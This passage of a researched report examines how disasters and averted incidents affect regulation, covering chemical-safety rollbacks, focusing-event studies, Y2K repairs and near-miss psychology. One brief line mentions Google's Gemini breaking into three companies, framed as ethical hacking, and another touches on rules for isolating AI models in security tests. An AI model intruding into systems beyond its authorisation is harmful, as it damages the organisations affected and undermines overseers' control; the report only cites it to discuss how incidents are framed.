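The 2024 rule still stands, but the EPA is trying to undo much of it. The agency announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule and published a proposed replacement, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, on February 24, 2026. The Office of Management and Budget lists estimated savings to industry of about $235 million to $242 million a year. Most of the 2024 rule's new duties don't apply until May 2027, so the EPA could remove them before any plant has to comply. Several states and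 industry groups have also challenged the 2024 rule in court, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

*EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (Mills and Brogdon, 2026) reports that the EPA's proposal would cut back outside audits, employee participation and public access to information. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) adds that existing facilities would no longer have to analyse safer technologies. This analysis involves studying whether a plant could use a less dangerous chemical or store less of it. The owners of the Institute plant studied those options in private for decades.

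The CSB has called the proposal "a significant step backwards", and its own future is uncertain. The White House has proposed ending the agency's funding, arguing that it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Maui News reports that the CSB has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, and that Congress has rejected several earlier attempts to abolish it. It was still operating in the autumn of 2026. In October it reported that an Ohio company had not answered its letters after a fatal explosion in 2021, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026). In November it renewed a warning about equipment for shutting off chemical leaks remotely. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) links that safety gap to three disasters in 2019, and notes that the CSB's recommendations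 to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years.

Two fatal accidents in the spring of 2026 did not lead the EPA to withdraw its proposal. In April, a hydrogen sulfide release at Catalyst Refiners, another company in Institute, killed two workers and injured at least 30 other people (gHale, 2026, *Details Revealed in Fatal WV Gas Release*). In May, a chemical tank collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. An inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed (ABC13, 2026, *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*). Before the collapse, the White House had asked Congress to eliminate the CSB (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*).

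It is too early to judge the political effects of these accidents, because Birkland would look for them over two years. So far, 13 deaths have not changed the administration's course on chemical safety, and a near miss would presumably have influenced it even less.

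## How often disasters themselves change policy: studies since 1997

Disasters often change policy very little, and the fatal chemical accidents of spring 2026 have changed little so far. When an averted incident leads to no new rule, a real disaster may not have led to one either. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of disasters that produce regulation. Researchers have instead tested whether places with more or worse disasters change their policies more, and have studied what distinguishes the disasters that do have an effect.

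### Birkland's comparison of four kinds of disaster

For the 1997 book *After Disaster*, Birkland gathered data on the size of each earthquake, hurricane, oil spill or nuclear accident (such as deaths and property damage) and its scope (how many people it might reasonably affect). Birkland then measured how much the agenda grew around the event, to see which features made people pay more attention. In the 2019 conference draft, Birkland concedes having measured the amount of discussion but not its content. The method also covers only the early stages of response.

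The *Exxon Valdez* spill is the clearest case of a disaster changing policy. When the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, legislation on oil spill clean-ups had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland attributes much of the spill's influence to live pictures of oiled wildlife in a wilderness that meant a lot to Americans who had never been there. Birkland doubts that the spill would have had the same effect 20 years earlier, when such pictures were harder to transmit, and thinks that a spill in an industrial area would have seemed less shocking.

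Legislators had been arguing about the ideas for the law since the 1970s, so the ideas did not have to come from the spill. Birkland now says that focusing events in general can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but don't create new policies by themselves.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had less concrete results in Birkland's comparison. Part of the reactor core melted but little radiation escaped, so the incident was contained, though very public. Birkland attributes the weaker results to the accident's intangible effects and to nuclear politics that were already highly polarised. It is hard to separate these two reasons using one accident. Supporters of nuclear power could argue that the safety systems had worked, while opponents could argue that the public had been lucky. Outside Congress, the accident led the Nuclear Regulatory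 Commission to tighten its requirements for operator training and emergency planning.

Birkland looked more closely at organised groups in a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. Environmental groups can direct public anger at a particular company after an oil spill, but an earthquake has no culprit and its remedies are technical. Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, expects hurricanes to mobilise more people than earthquakes because discussion of earthquake safety tends to stay among scientists. The political scientist Peter May calls such cases "policies without publics". Rules on how to isolate an AI model during a security test could easily become another such case.

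### Fading attention and solutions prepared in advance

In a 1972 article called "Up and Down with Ecology", the American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a domestic problem rises and falls. The cycle has five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem exists but mainly concerns specialists.
2. People discover the problem with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it.
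3. They realise how much real progress would cost.
4. Their interest gradually declines.
5. The problem drops out of public debate, whether or not anyone has solved it.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compares this pattern with the activity of government organisations. That activity peaked when public concern was highest or immediately afterwards.

Birkland's theory resembles Downs's, but DeLeo and colleagues point out that Downs expects alarm to wear off as people discover the costs, whereas Birkland argues that an event can leave lasting changes in institutions and attitudes. The Oil Pollution Act, for example, stayed in force after the public lost interest in the Alaska spill.

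Officials had already debated many of the aviation security measures adopted after September 11, 2001. Those debates followed the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996. Warnement, citing Birkland, describes the ideas as "on the shelf" when the 2001 attacks made it possible to adopt them quickly. Investigators eventually traced the TWA explosion to a fuel tank and found no sign of an attack, so an event can evidently lead to security proposals even when it turns out not to have been an attack.

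Birkland, Camilleri and Warnement (2014), in *Idea Emergence Agenda Change, and Learning*, suggest that when policymakers fail to learn from a disaster, it may be more because they lack policy ideas than because they are unwilling to learn. But a ready-made solution isn't necessarily a good one. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters simply give existing programmes more money, without anyone looking closely at whether those programmes work.

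An averted incident can also influence policy in this delayed way, by prompting somebody to draft a rule that isn't adopted until after a disaster years later. A researcher who checks only the two years after the incident would conclude that it had no effect, while one who studies only the disaster would attribute the rule entirely to it.

### Single events and accumulated ones

Warnement therefore argues for studying a whole series of events over decades. O'Donovan's *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change* (2017) tested a version of this idea using American floods. Some states have adopted policies to buy land that floods repeatedly, so that people no longer live on it. O'Donovan built indices of the focusing events that accumulated in the ten years before a state adopted such a policy, expecting accumulation to matter more than the rarity of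 any one event.

DeLeo and colleagues cite this study for the claim that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, but O'Donovan's own conclusion is more moderate. The results supported the classic view that a focusing event can trigger policy change. They also suggested that the total over the three years before a change mattered, though O'Donovan calls that finding exploratory. It is safer to conclude that accumulated events can add to the effect of a single one than that single events rarely matter.

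This could work in at least two ways. Repeated floods might persuade people that the last one was not a fluke, and each flood gives officials more practice in working out what to do. *Policy Failure and Policy Learning*, a comparison of three American towns hit by tornadoes between 2007 and 2013, gives some support to the second explanation. It identifies prior experience with the problem and the capacity to learn as conditions that affect whether a town learns from failure. One of the towns, Moore in Oklahoma, suffered major tornadoes in 1999 and 2013 and adopted a stricter building code in 2014.

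Five similar near misses at five companies can't build on each other in either way if each company knows only about its own.

### Comparisons across countries

The studies so far mostly concern the United States, but *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries. It uses reports in which governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan adopted in 2005 to reduce the harm from natural hazards.

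The researchers calculated the change in each country's average score from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015. They compared this change with the number of hazard events in the country in 2007–2011 and with the resulting deaths, economic losses and people affected. They divided each disaster figure by the country's long-term average to judge whether the period was exceptional.

Of the 85 countries, 63 reported progress. But countries that had suffered more or worse events than usual did not report more progress than the others. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Controlling for national income, hazard type and starting scores changed little, as did using averages over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years.

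This is good evidence against the idea that disasters generally push governments into better preparation. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular disaster leads to a particular law, for several reasons:

- Governments graded themselves, and different countries may have understood the scale differently.
- The starting scores cover the same years as the disasters. If a country had a flood in 2007 and reformed its policies in 2008, the reform could raise its starting score and make the later change look smaller.
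- A severe period by a country's own standards could still be mild. Australia's 21 deaths counted as almost three times its average, and few people would expect them to transform national policy.
- The scores can miss reforms in a single industry. Japan scored zero for policy change despite the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, yet it created a new nuclear regulator in 2012.

Countries also differed widely around these averages. Chile and Japan are both rich and had economic losses far above their long-term averages, but Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries. Nohrstedt and colleagues recommend studying such pairs in depth to find out what happened politically in one country but not the other.

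*Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) gives one possible reason why a disaster might alarm people without changing policy. A disaster makes voters expect more disasters, which should increase support for prevention. But it also destroys wealth, and the government must rebuild, which leaves less money and staff time for anything else. In the paper's model, prevention falls when the second effect is larger, and a more severe disaster can reduce it further.

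They illustrate the argument with 1990, when eight major storms hit Western Europe in quick succession. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had exceptionally many disasters that year compared with their own past. Over the next decade, these four countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other Western European countries. Public concern about global warming, meanwhile, tended to rise most in the countries where the storms did the most economic damage.

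Sixteen countries are too few to establish the cause, and Galanis and colleagues present the case only as an illustration. Neither group had passed any such laws in the 1980s, so it is hard to tell whether the two groups were comparable at the start. A storm is also an indirect argument for cutting emissions. Galanis and colleagues cite Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray's comparison of 15 local cases, in which policy changes after extreme weather mostly dealt with managing the next event.

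If the explanation is right, though, a near miss leaves a government with more resources to act than a disaster does, because there is little or nothing to rebuild. A near miss presumably also causes much less alarm, and this research does not show which difference matters more.

### Why averted incidents are harder to test

Researchers can't simply repeat the disaster studies for averted incidents, because the usual data exclude them. The database that Nohrstedt and colleagues used includes an event only if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. A flood that a levee holds back would normally not appear in it. Birkland measures size by deaths and property damage, which are close to zero in most averted incidents, however dangerous they were.

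Newspapers and company disclosures are an alternative source, but they cover an unrepresentative selection of near misses. Suppose an industry has 200 near misses in ten years, the public hears about 20 of them, and new rules follow 4. A researcher working from newspapers would find that 20% of near misses led to rules, when the true share is 2%. Neither figure measures the effect of secrecy on regulation, which depends on how many of the 180 secret incidents would have led to rules if people had known about them.

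Incidents that become public probably differ from those that don't in ways that also affect regulation. Some are too conspicuous to hide, like the explosion at Bayer's plant in Institute, West Virginia. A company may disclose others because it already expects regulation or wants to influence it. A new reporting rule can also cause a sudden rise in recorded incidents, which could be mistaken for the reason the rule was introduced.

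Even for a well-documented incident, something else may have caused the law that followed. Suppose an AI company discloses a breach in September, an election in November brings in a majority that favours regulation, and a law passes in the spring. The sponsors will probably mention the breach in their speeches, but they might have passed the same law without it. Earlier disasters cause the same difficulty. Bhopal, for example, makes it hard to tell how much the 1985 leak at Institute influenced policy. If events mostly speed up existing trends, as Birkland suggests, an incident may only have made the law pass sooner.

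A fair comparison would start from a list of incidents compiled before anyone knew their political consequences, such as a regulator's confidential register. Researchers would rate each incident by how much harm it could have done, regardless of how famous it became. They would then match averted incidents with disasters that involved the same hazard, in the same industry and under the same government. The United Airlines near miss and the crash of TWA flight 514 are a much closer match than Institute and Torrance.

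Researchers would also need to count the rules adopted in periods without any incident, since legislatures pass some safety laws then too. They should decide in advance which stage of response counts as success and how long to wait for it, or they will be tempted to end the observation period whenever a law happens to pass.

To measure the effect of secrecy itself, researchers would have to compare disclosed and undisclosed incidents that were equally dangerous. The best cases would be those where disclosure depended on chance, for example because a journalist obtained one company's records but not another's.

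## The year 2000 computer problem and the preparedness paradox

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is probably the best-known prevented threat. Programmers around the world spent years repairing old software, and on January 1, 2000, very little went wrong. Some countries and companies did far less than others, so researchers can compare the two groups, which they can rarely do with averted incidents.

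### How two-digit dates go wrong

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s. To save space, programmers stored 1970 as 70 and had the software assume that every year began with 19. Bowen (2015), an Australian blogger who began a computing degree in 1989, illustrates the fault with a program that subtracts the year of birth from the current year to get somebody's age. For a person born in 1970:

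- In 1995 the program calculates 95 − 70 = 25, which is correct.
- In 2000 it calculates 00 − 70 = −70, when the answer should be 30.

The program might then stop with an error, or it might carry on with an age of −70.

Comparing two-digit years also causes errors. In 1998, a shop's software checking a card valid until 2001 would compare 98 with 01 and treat the card as 97 years out of date. Failures therefore began well before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) recounts that in 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited a 104-year-old woman to join a class of four-year-olds because her year of birth was recorded as "88".

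The permanent repair was to store all four digits, but this meant changing every program and file that used the date. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the fault, because a program using that rule would read 2020 as 1920.

### A deadline instead of a disaster

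The programmer Bob Bemer noticed the year 2000 problem in 1958 and spent the next twenty years trying and failing to interest IBM and the US government in it. Even in May 1995, a British survey of 535 organisations found that 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were. 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

Attention grew as 2000 approached. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients they would not approve their accounts without proof that essential systems would work in 2000. In 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American effort in February, the Senate created the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in April, and the G8 leaders had Y2K on their agenda in May. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for federal systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The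 Year 2000 Computer Problem*. The Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (February 1999) described "a worldwide collective crisis".

Y2K opened the kind of scheduled policy window that Kingdon described, before there was any serious harm. It doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because everybody could see it coming. But the date created much of the pressure to act that a disaster usually creates. Politicians could not postpone it, and the fault was easy to explain to people who knew nothing about software. A solution was also available, since programmers knew how to correct a date once they had found it.

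Even with a fixed deadline, politicians took an interest too late for a full repair at low cost, as Quiggin (2005) points out in *The Y2K scare*. Most other hazards have no deadline, which limits how far anyone can copy this example.

### The repair work and what it cost

Organisations listed their systems, worked out which ones used dates, and repaired or replaced those. Then they set the clocks forward to test them. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down so that nobody could enter or leave, and the time clocks used to calculate pay stopped working. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those, or three or four devices, had a fault.

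*Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999) reports that the US government had repaired 99% of its most important systems by November 1999.

Nobody agreed on how to count the cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), its final report, collected several estimates:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
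| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and businesses | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

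Estimates of Y2K spending in the United States differ by a factor of more than two. The Commerce Department noted that Y2K led companies to buy new computers earlier than they otherwise would have, so some of the money would have been spent anyway.

### Two laws and an international network

Companies were reluctant to tell each other what they had found, because a customer could sue them if a statement about a product turned out to be wrong. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited the liability of companies that made such statements in good faith. It also eased companies' fear that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law. These protections resemble the FAA's waiver for pilots who report their own mistakes.

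The Y2K Act followed in July 1999. It aimed to discourage frivolous lawsuits and to get companies to fix faults or settle disputes before going to court.

Both laws were in force before January 2000, so a prevented threat can reach the last of the five stages of response without a disaster. However, neither law required repairs. They reduced companies' legal risks, which an industry will accept much more readily than a new duty. The Senate Special Committee considered top-down regulation impractical in the time available, except in industries that were already heavily regulated, such as finance. There the Securities and Exchange Commission used its existing powers to take action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. Elsewhere, the pressure for repairs came mostly from auditors, customers and the fear of being sued.

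Other countries started later. The United Nations held its first Y2K meeting in December 1998, with delegates from about 120 countries. John Koskinen, who chaired Clinton's council, said that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort.

Between the two meetings, national officials set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center with money from the World Bank. It had no power over governments. It sent bulletins to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days, organised regional conferences and published countries' reports on their own progress. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) attributes the cooperation to a common threat with a fixed deadline and to countries' dependence on one another. A country that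 had repaired its own systems could still suffer if a neighbour that supplied its gas had not.

### What failed in January 2000

The Senate Special Committee counted hundreds of reported problems but no serious disruption. Its list includes these:

- Some shops that had not installed a free software update charged customers' credit cards twice.
- A bank's fault delayed $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, by a day.
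- A US military satellite intelligence system failed at its ground station.
- About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down.
- A boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat.

The committee could not verify each incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it. The repairs themselves caused some of the failures. In Milwaukee, for example, new software meant to prevent date faults filled the government pages of the telephone directory with errors.

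The list is probably also too short. Companies had no reason to publicise a fault they could fix quietly. Officially, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had found some there. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people overseas were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

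One of the worst known cases was discovered only after the committee had closed. Computers in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until staff found the fault in late May 2000. As a result, 154 women received wrong estimates of the chance that their babies would have Down syndrome. The error led directly to two abortions, and four babies with the condition were born to women who had been told their risk was low.

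### Testing the preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger by the harm it caused, even when preparation kept that harm small. *The last word on Y2K*, by the economist Arthur (2000), illustrates it with a fable about a German town in the year 999. The town hires rat preventers at great expense, no rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they have wasted their money.

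The fable has a weakness as a defence of the Y2K effort, because the rat preventers could make the same case if there had never been any rats. We would expect a quiet New Year if the repairs worked, but also if the fault was never very dangerous, so the quiet in the United States can't settle whether the repairs were needed. The useful evidence comes from places that made few repairs.

Quiggin, an Australian economist who predicted in 1999 that little would happen, relies on evidence from places that prepared less. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Yet neither country suffered noticeably more than Britain or Australia. Small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare also reopened in January with few problems.

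Quiggin also argues from timing. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, which implies about twice as many afterwards. Since no critical system had failed by late 1999, Quiggin thinks the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. This argument is less convincing than the comparison with Italy, because many organisations had already repaired their most critical systems by then.

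Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. A better policy would have been to repair vital systems thoroughly and "fix on failure" everywhere else, that is, repair other systems only if they broke.

The defenders of the repair effort have several replies.

**Other countries benefited from the early work.** In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code. People expected the price to rise above $4, but it fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adds that late starters could use early starters' test results to see which equipment was safe to ignore. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Quiggin answers that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too. That is a fair point about Australia, but not every country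 could have copied, because somebody had to build the tools and test the equipment first.

**Late starters did more than they appeared to.** The Senate Special Committee thinks that outsiders underestimated the repairs made in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations also turned their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty. This helps explain why Italy had few problems, but it also partly supports Quiggin, because these measures were much cheaper than a full repair.

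Differences in how much countries depended on computers can't explain most of the variation in their year 2000 spending. The Cooperation Center compared 50 countries' spending, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, and its index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Less dependence on computers is a plausible explanation for low spending in very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. The Center also points to late starters' lower costs and to spending that was harder to see in some countries.

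Tests found real faults. Without testing, Chrysler's plant would presumably have had problems on its first day back in January 2000. An earlier leap-year fault shows more clearly what a warning could prevent. On December 31, 1996, the control software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of the year and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to override the system by hand, which saved millions of dollars.

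Kraft's results, by contrast, suggest that such faults were rare in industrial equipment. The Senate Special Committee reached a similar conclusion about embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery, lifts and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the end of 1999, the estimate had fallen to 0.001%.

The preparedness paradox therefore explains only part of the quiet New Year. In payroll, banking and benefit systems, which use dates constantly, the repairs very likely prevented serious trouble. Embedded chips posed much less danger than people had feared, and most checks of them found nothing. The checking still had some value, because nobody knew the failure rate before the tests. But it probably went on for too long, and some of it was plainly pointless. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting and had no reason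 to belittle the work, says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements.

"Fix on failure" also has the limit that it works only when the failure is obvious, as with a dead cash register. Quiggin's examples don't show this limit. In Sheffield, the computers kept producing believable results, and nobody noticed the fault for almost five months.

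Nobody can say what share of the money was wasted, because no government seriously evaluated the effort afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official account was a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits. The main accounts also come from people with a stake in the answer. The Senate Special Committee and the Cooperation Center were judging their own work, Thomas had sold Y2K services, and Quiggin was defending a public prediction.

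However, Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is persuasive. A manager who argued for doing less would get little credit if right and a great deal of blame if wrong, possibly in court. Overspending carried almost no risk, because if nothing happened, managers could credit the repairs. Politicians usually have weaker incentives to prevent disasters, since voters seldom reward them for it, but with Y2K the fear of lawsuits pushed organisations towards prevention.

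### What lasted after 2000

The special institutions closed almost immediately. The Senate Special Committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, and the Cooperation Center was due to close on March 1. Clinton's council ended on March 31, two days after issuing its final report, according to The IT Law Wiki. The Senate Special Committee had suggested that a similar international body might be useful for future technology problems, but it did not recommend keeping the Center open.

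Some of the practical gains lasted longer. Many organisations had made their first complete list of their computer systems, and governments and companies had written and rehearsed plans for working without them. When the September 11, 2001 attacks cut off power and communications in lower Manhattan, financial firms switched to backup systems, many of which dated from the Y2K preparations. It is harder to tell how widely the habit of planning survived, because most of the praise for it comes from reports written within weeks of the date change.

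Y2K did not create a general duty for American software makers to build safer products. The 1998 and 1999 laws dealt only with Y2K, and both protected companies from claims. Once the deadline passed, Congress lost its main reason to act. The Senate Special Committee's final report named attacks on computer networks as the next big challenge. Its list of matters for Congress included a possible requirement for internet providers to restore service after an attack, but nothing about software quality in general.

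The committee also warned that many organisations had made temporary repairs. Some of these repairs expired in 2020, when windowed software began to read the year as 1920 and parking meters in New York City stopped accepting credit cards.

### How Y2K came to be remembered as a false alarm

In late 1999, Clinton hoped people would look back on Y2K as a final "headache" before the new century rather than its first crisis, according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. By then, officials were predicting only minor trouble. But some writers had predicted the collapse of society, and compared with that prediction, an uneventful January would have made Y2K look like a hoax.

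The mood changed in less than a week. On January 6, 2000, Rankin (2000) was already replying in the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* to people who called the bug a conspiracy by computer consultants. In February, the Cooperation Center complained that "second guessing" had become the main issue for national coordinators. The official reports defending the work appeared in February and March, after most people had stopped paying attention.

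In 2005 Quiggin wrote that it was widely accepted that the Y2K sceptics had been right. Ten years later Bowen responded to a newspaper columnist who had implied that Y2K was a hoax. The announcement for a 2017 lecture by Thomas on Y2K mentioned a "widespread belief" that consultants had invented the bug to make money. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, critics similarly claimed that the threat had been exaggerated.

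Twenty-five years after the date change, Quiggin found in the column *Y2K* that hardly anyone involved had changed their mind. Programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that worked, while most other people remember "another panic and false alarm". Several programmers replied below the column, including one who had worked on medical laboratory software and described finding faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland.

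The public rarely heard such stories at the time. Surveys before the date change found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K failures, almost none of which had become public. The 1998 law protected companies that shared information about their readiness, but it did not require them to publish the faults they had found and fixed. Records of those faults would have been the best evidence that at least part of the danger was real.

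## Why people and voters discount disasters that did not happen: research since 2008

Y2K is an awkward case for studying how people react to an averted disaster, because experts still disagree about how dangerous the fault was. In an experiment, researchers can control how large the danger is and how close it comes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school have run such experiments since 2008 and found that people tend to treat a near miss as a success. Political scientists disagree about whether voters reward politicians for preventing disasters.

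### How people judge the manager of a near miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version of the scenario, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck helped avert failure.

The participants rated the manager of the near miss about the same as the manager of the success and significantly differently from the manager of the failure, even though luck separated the near miss from the failure. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that organisations lose a chance to learn when they don't hold managers to account for near misses. Legislatures probably lose one too, because they have little reason to hold a hearing when nobody appears to have done anything wrong.

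Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies tested how information about near misses affects people's choices. In one experiment, they showed everyone data on failures and also gave one group a paragraph about near misses. In another task, students ran the daily operations of a vehicle, where they could consult estimates of wheel damage and earn payoffs. Information about near misses led people to choose the riskier option.

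Dillon and Tinsley think near misses made these people feel less at risk, without necessarily changing the probability of failure they would have given if asked. They also considered whether people had sensibly lowered their estimate of the danger, but preferred the first explanation. For example, a driver who has safely crossed an icy bridge ten times may still know the accident rate but no longer slow down. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, officials who publish an accurate probability after a near miss may not restore the alarm that the harmless outcome took away.

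These studies are only indirect evidence about politics. Participants rated a manager or made a choice of their own, and nobody asked them whether they wanted a new rule for other people.

### "We were safe" and "we were almost hit"

People don't always find a near miss reassuring. Writing for PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, the researchers give the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because trees happen to stand in the way. The owners could conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that only a few trees saved them. The researchers call the first conclusion a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one.

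Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that when people saw near misses as disasters that did not occur, they underestimated later hazards and took more risks. When people saw them as disasters that almost happened, they became more cautious.

This gives a lot of influence to whoever describes the incident first. Google's comparison of Gemini to an ethical hacker encourages the resilient reading. Saying that the model broke into three companies would be just as accurate, and would sound much more like a disaster that almost happened.

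Airlines also treat some near misses as warnings and others as routine. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked how US airlines could keep improving now that accidents are so rare, with 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. According to the Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only when there were obvious signs of a major risk.

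In practice, "obvious" mostly meant that the same kind of event had caused an accident before. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, but didn't look closely at aircraft that rolled on the runway when they should have been stationary. Some of this may be sensible, because a fire on board is probably more dangerous than a rolling aircraft, but it also means that a hazard that has never caused an accident will get little attention, however serious it is. Madsen also said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, so other industries presumably miss even more.

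Managers can change how their staff interpret near misses. A later study of NASA, described by ScienceBlog, found that the agency recorded near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart in 2003, launched during a period when NASA staff reported few near misses.

The experiments and the airline data support the same basic finding, which makes it more believable. However, Dillon and Tinsley worked on all three papers named here, so results from an unconnected team would be stronger confirmation.

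### When it is reasonable to feel safer

According to the abstract of the 2012 paper, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people "illegitimately underestimate" danger after a near miss. But a near miss is sometimes a good reason to worry less. If a hundred storms have approached a town and none has flooded it, the residents have some evidence that their flood defences work.

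Experts can make the opposite mistake and read too much into near misses. Sandman points out in *Interpreting Near Misses* that after every serious accident, investigators look for earlier near misses and almost always find some. Nobody catalogues the near misses that no accident followed, so near misses look like better predictors of disaster than they are.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the same three near misses should alarm one person and reassure another. Both the frequency of dangerous events and the chance that each one becomes a disaster are uncertain.

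1. For the number of dangerous events a year, the person starts with a Gamma(1,1) distribution. This is a spread of possible rates, and its average is the first number divided by the second, so 1 a year. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the person updates by adding the number of events to the first number and the number of years to the second.
2. For the chance that an event becomes a disaster, the person starts with a Beta(1,9) distribution. Its average is the first number divided by the sum of both, so 1/10, or 0.10. The person adds disasters to the first number and near misses to the second.
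3. The two quantities are independent, so the person can multiply the averages. The expected number of disasters is 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 a year.
4. A year passes with three near misses and no disaster. The first distribution becomes Gamma(4,2), with an average of 2 events a year.
5. The second becomes Beta(1,12), with an average of 1/13, or about 0.077.
6. The new expected number of disasters is 2 × 0.077, or about 0.15 a year.

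This person should be about 50% more worried than before, because events are twice as common as the person thought, even though each one now looks a little less likely to end badly.

Now suppose another person starts with Beta(1,1), an average chance of 0.50 that a dangerous event becomes a disaster, and expects 0.50 disasters a year. After the same three near misses, the distribution is Beta(1,4), with an average of 0.20, and the expected number of disasters is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 a year. This person should feel safer, because three events in a row went much better than expected.

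If the first parameter of the Beta distribution stays at 1, the three near misses are bad news when the starting chance is below one in three and good news when it is above that.

Suppose the company hides all three near misses and the public believes no dangerous event took place. By the same arithmetic, the public's expected rate of events falls to 0.50 a year, and its estimate of the chance that each event becomes a disaster doesn't change.

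| What a person believes after one year | Expected disasters a year, starting from Beta(1,9) | Starting from Beta(1,1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (the starting point) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Three near misses, no disaster | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| No dangerous events at all | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In both columns, people who know about the near misses expect more disasters than people who think nothing happened, and in the first column they expect three times as many. So even when disclosure reassures people compared with what they believed a year earlier, secrecy reassures them more than disclosure does, and more than the facts justify. But the public may not assume that silence means there were no near misses. Someone who starts from Beta(1,9) and knows only that there was no disaster, because companies can hide everything else, would expect about 0.08 disasters a year.

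In the example, every near miss counts as evidence that dangerous events usually end well, regardless of what people can learn from the details. If an investigation finds that the safeguards failed and only the wind direction prevented deaths, people should think a disaster more likely next time.

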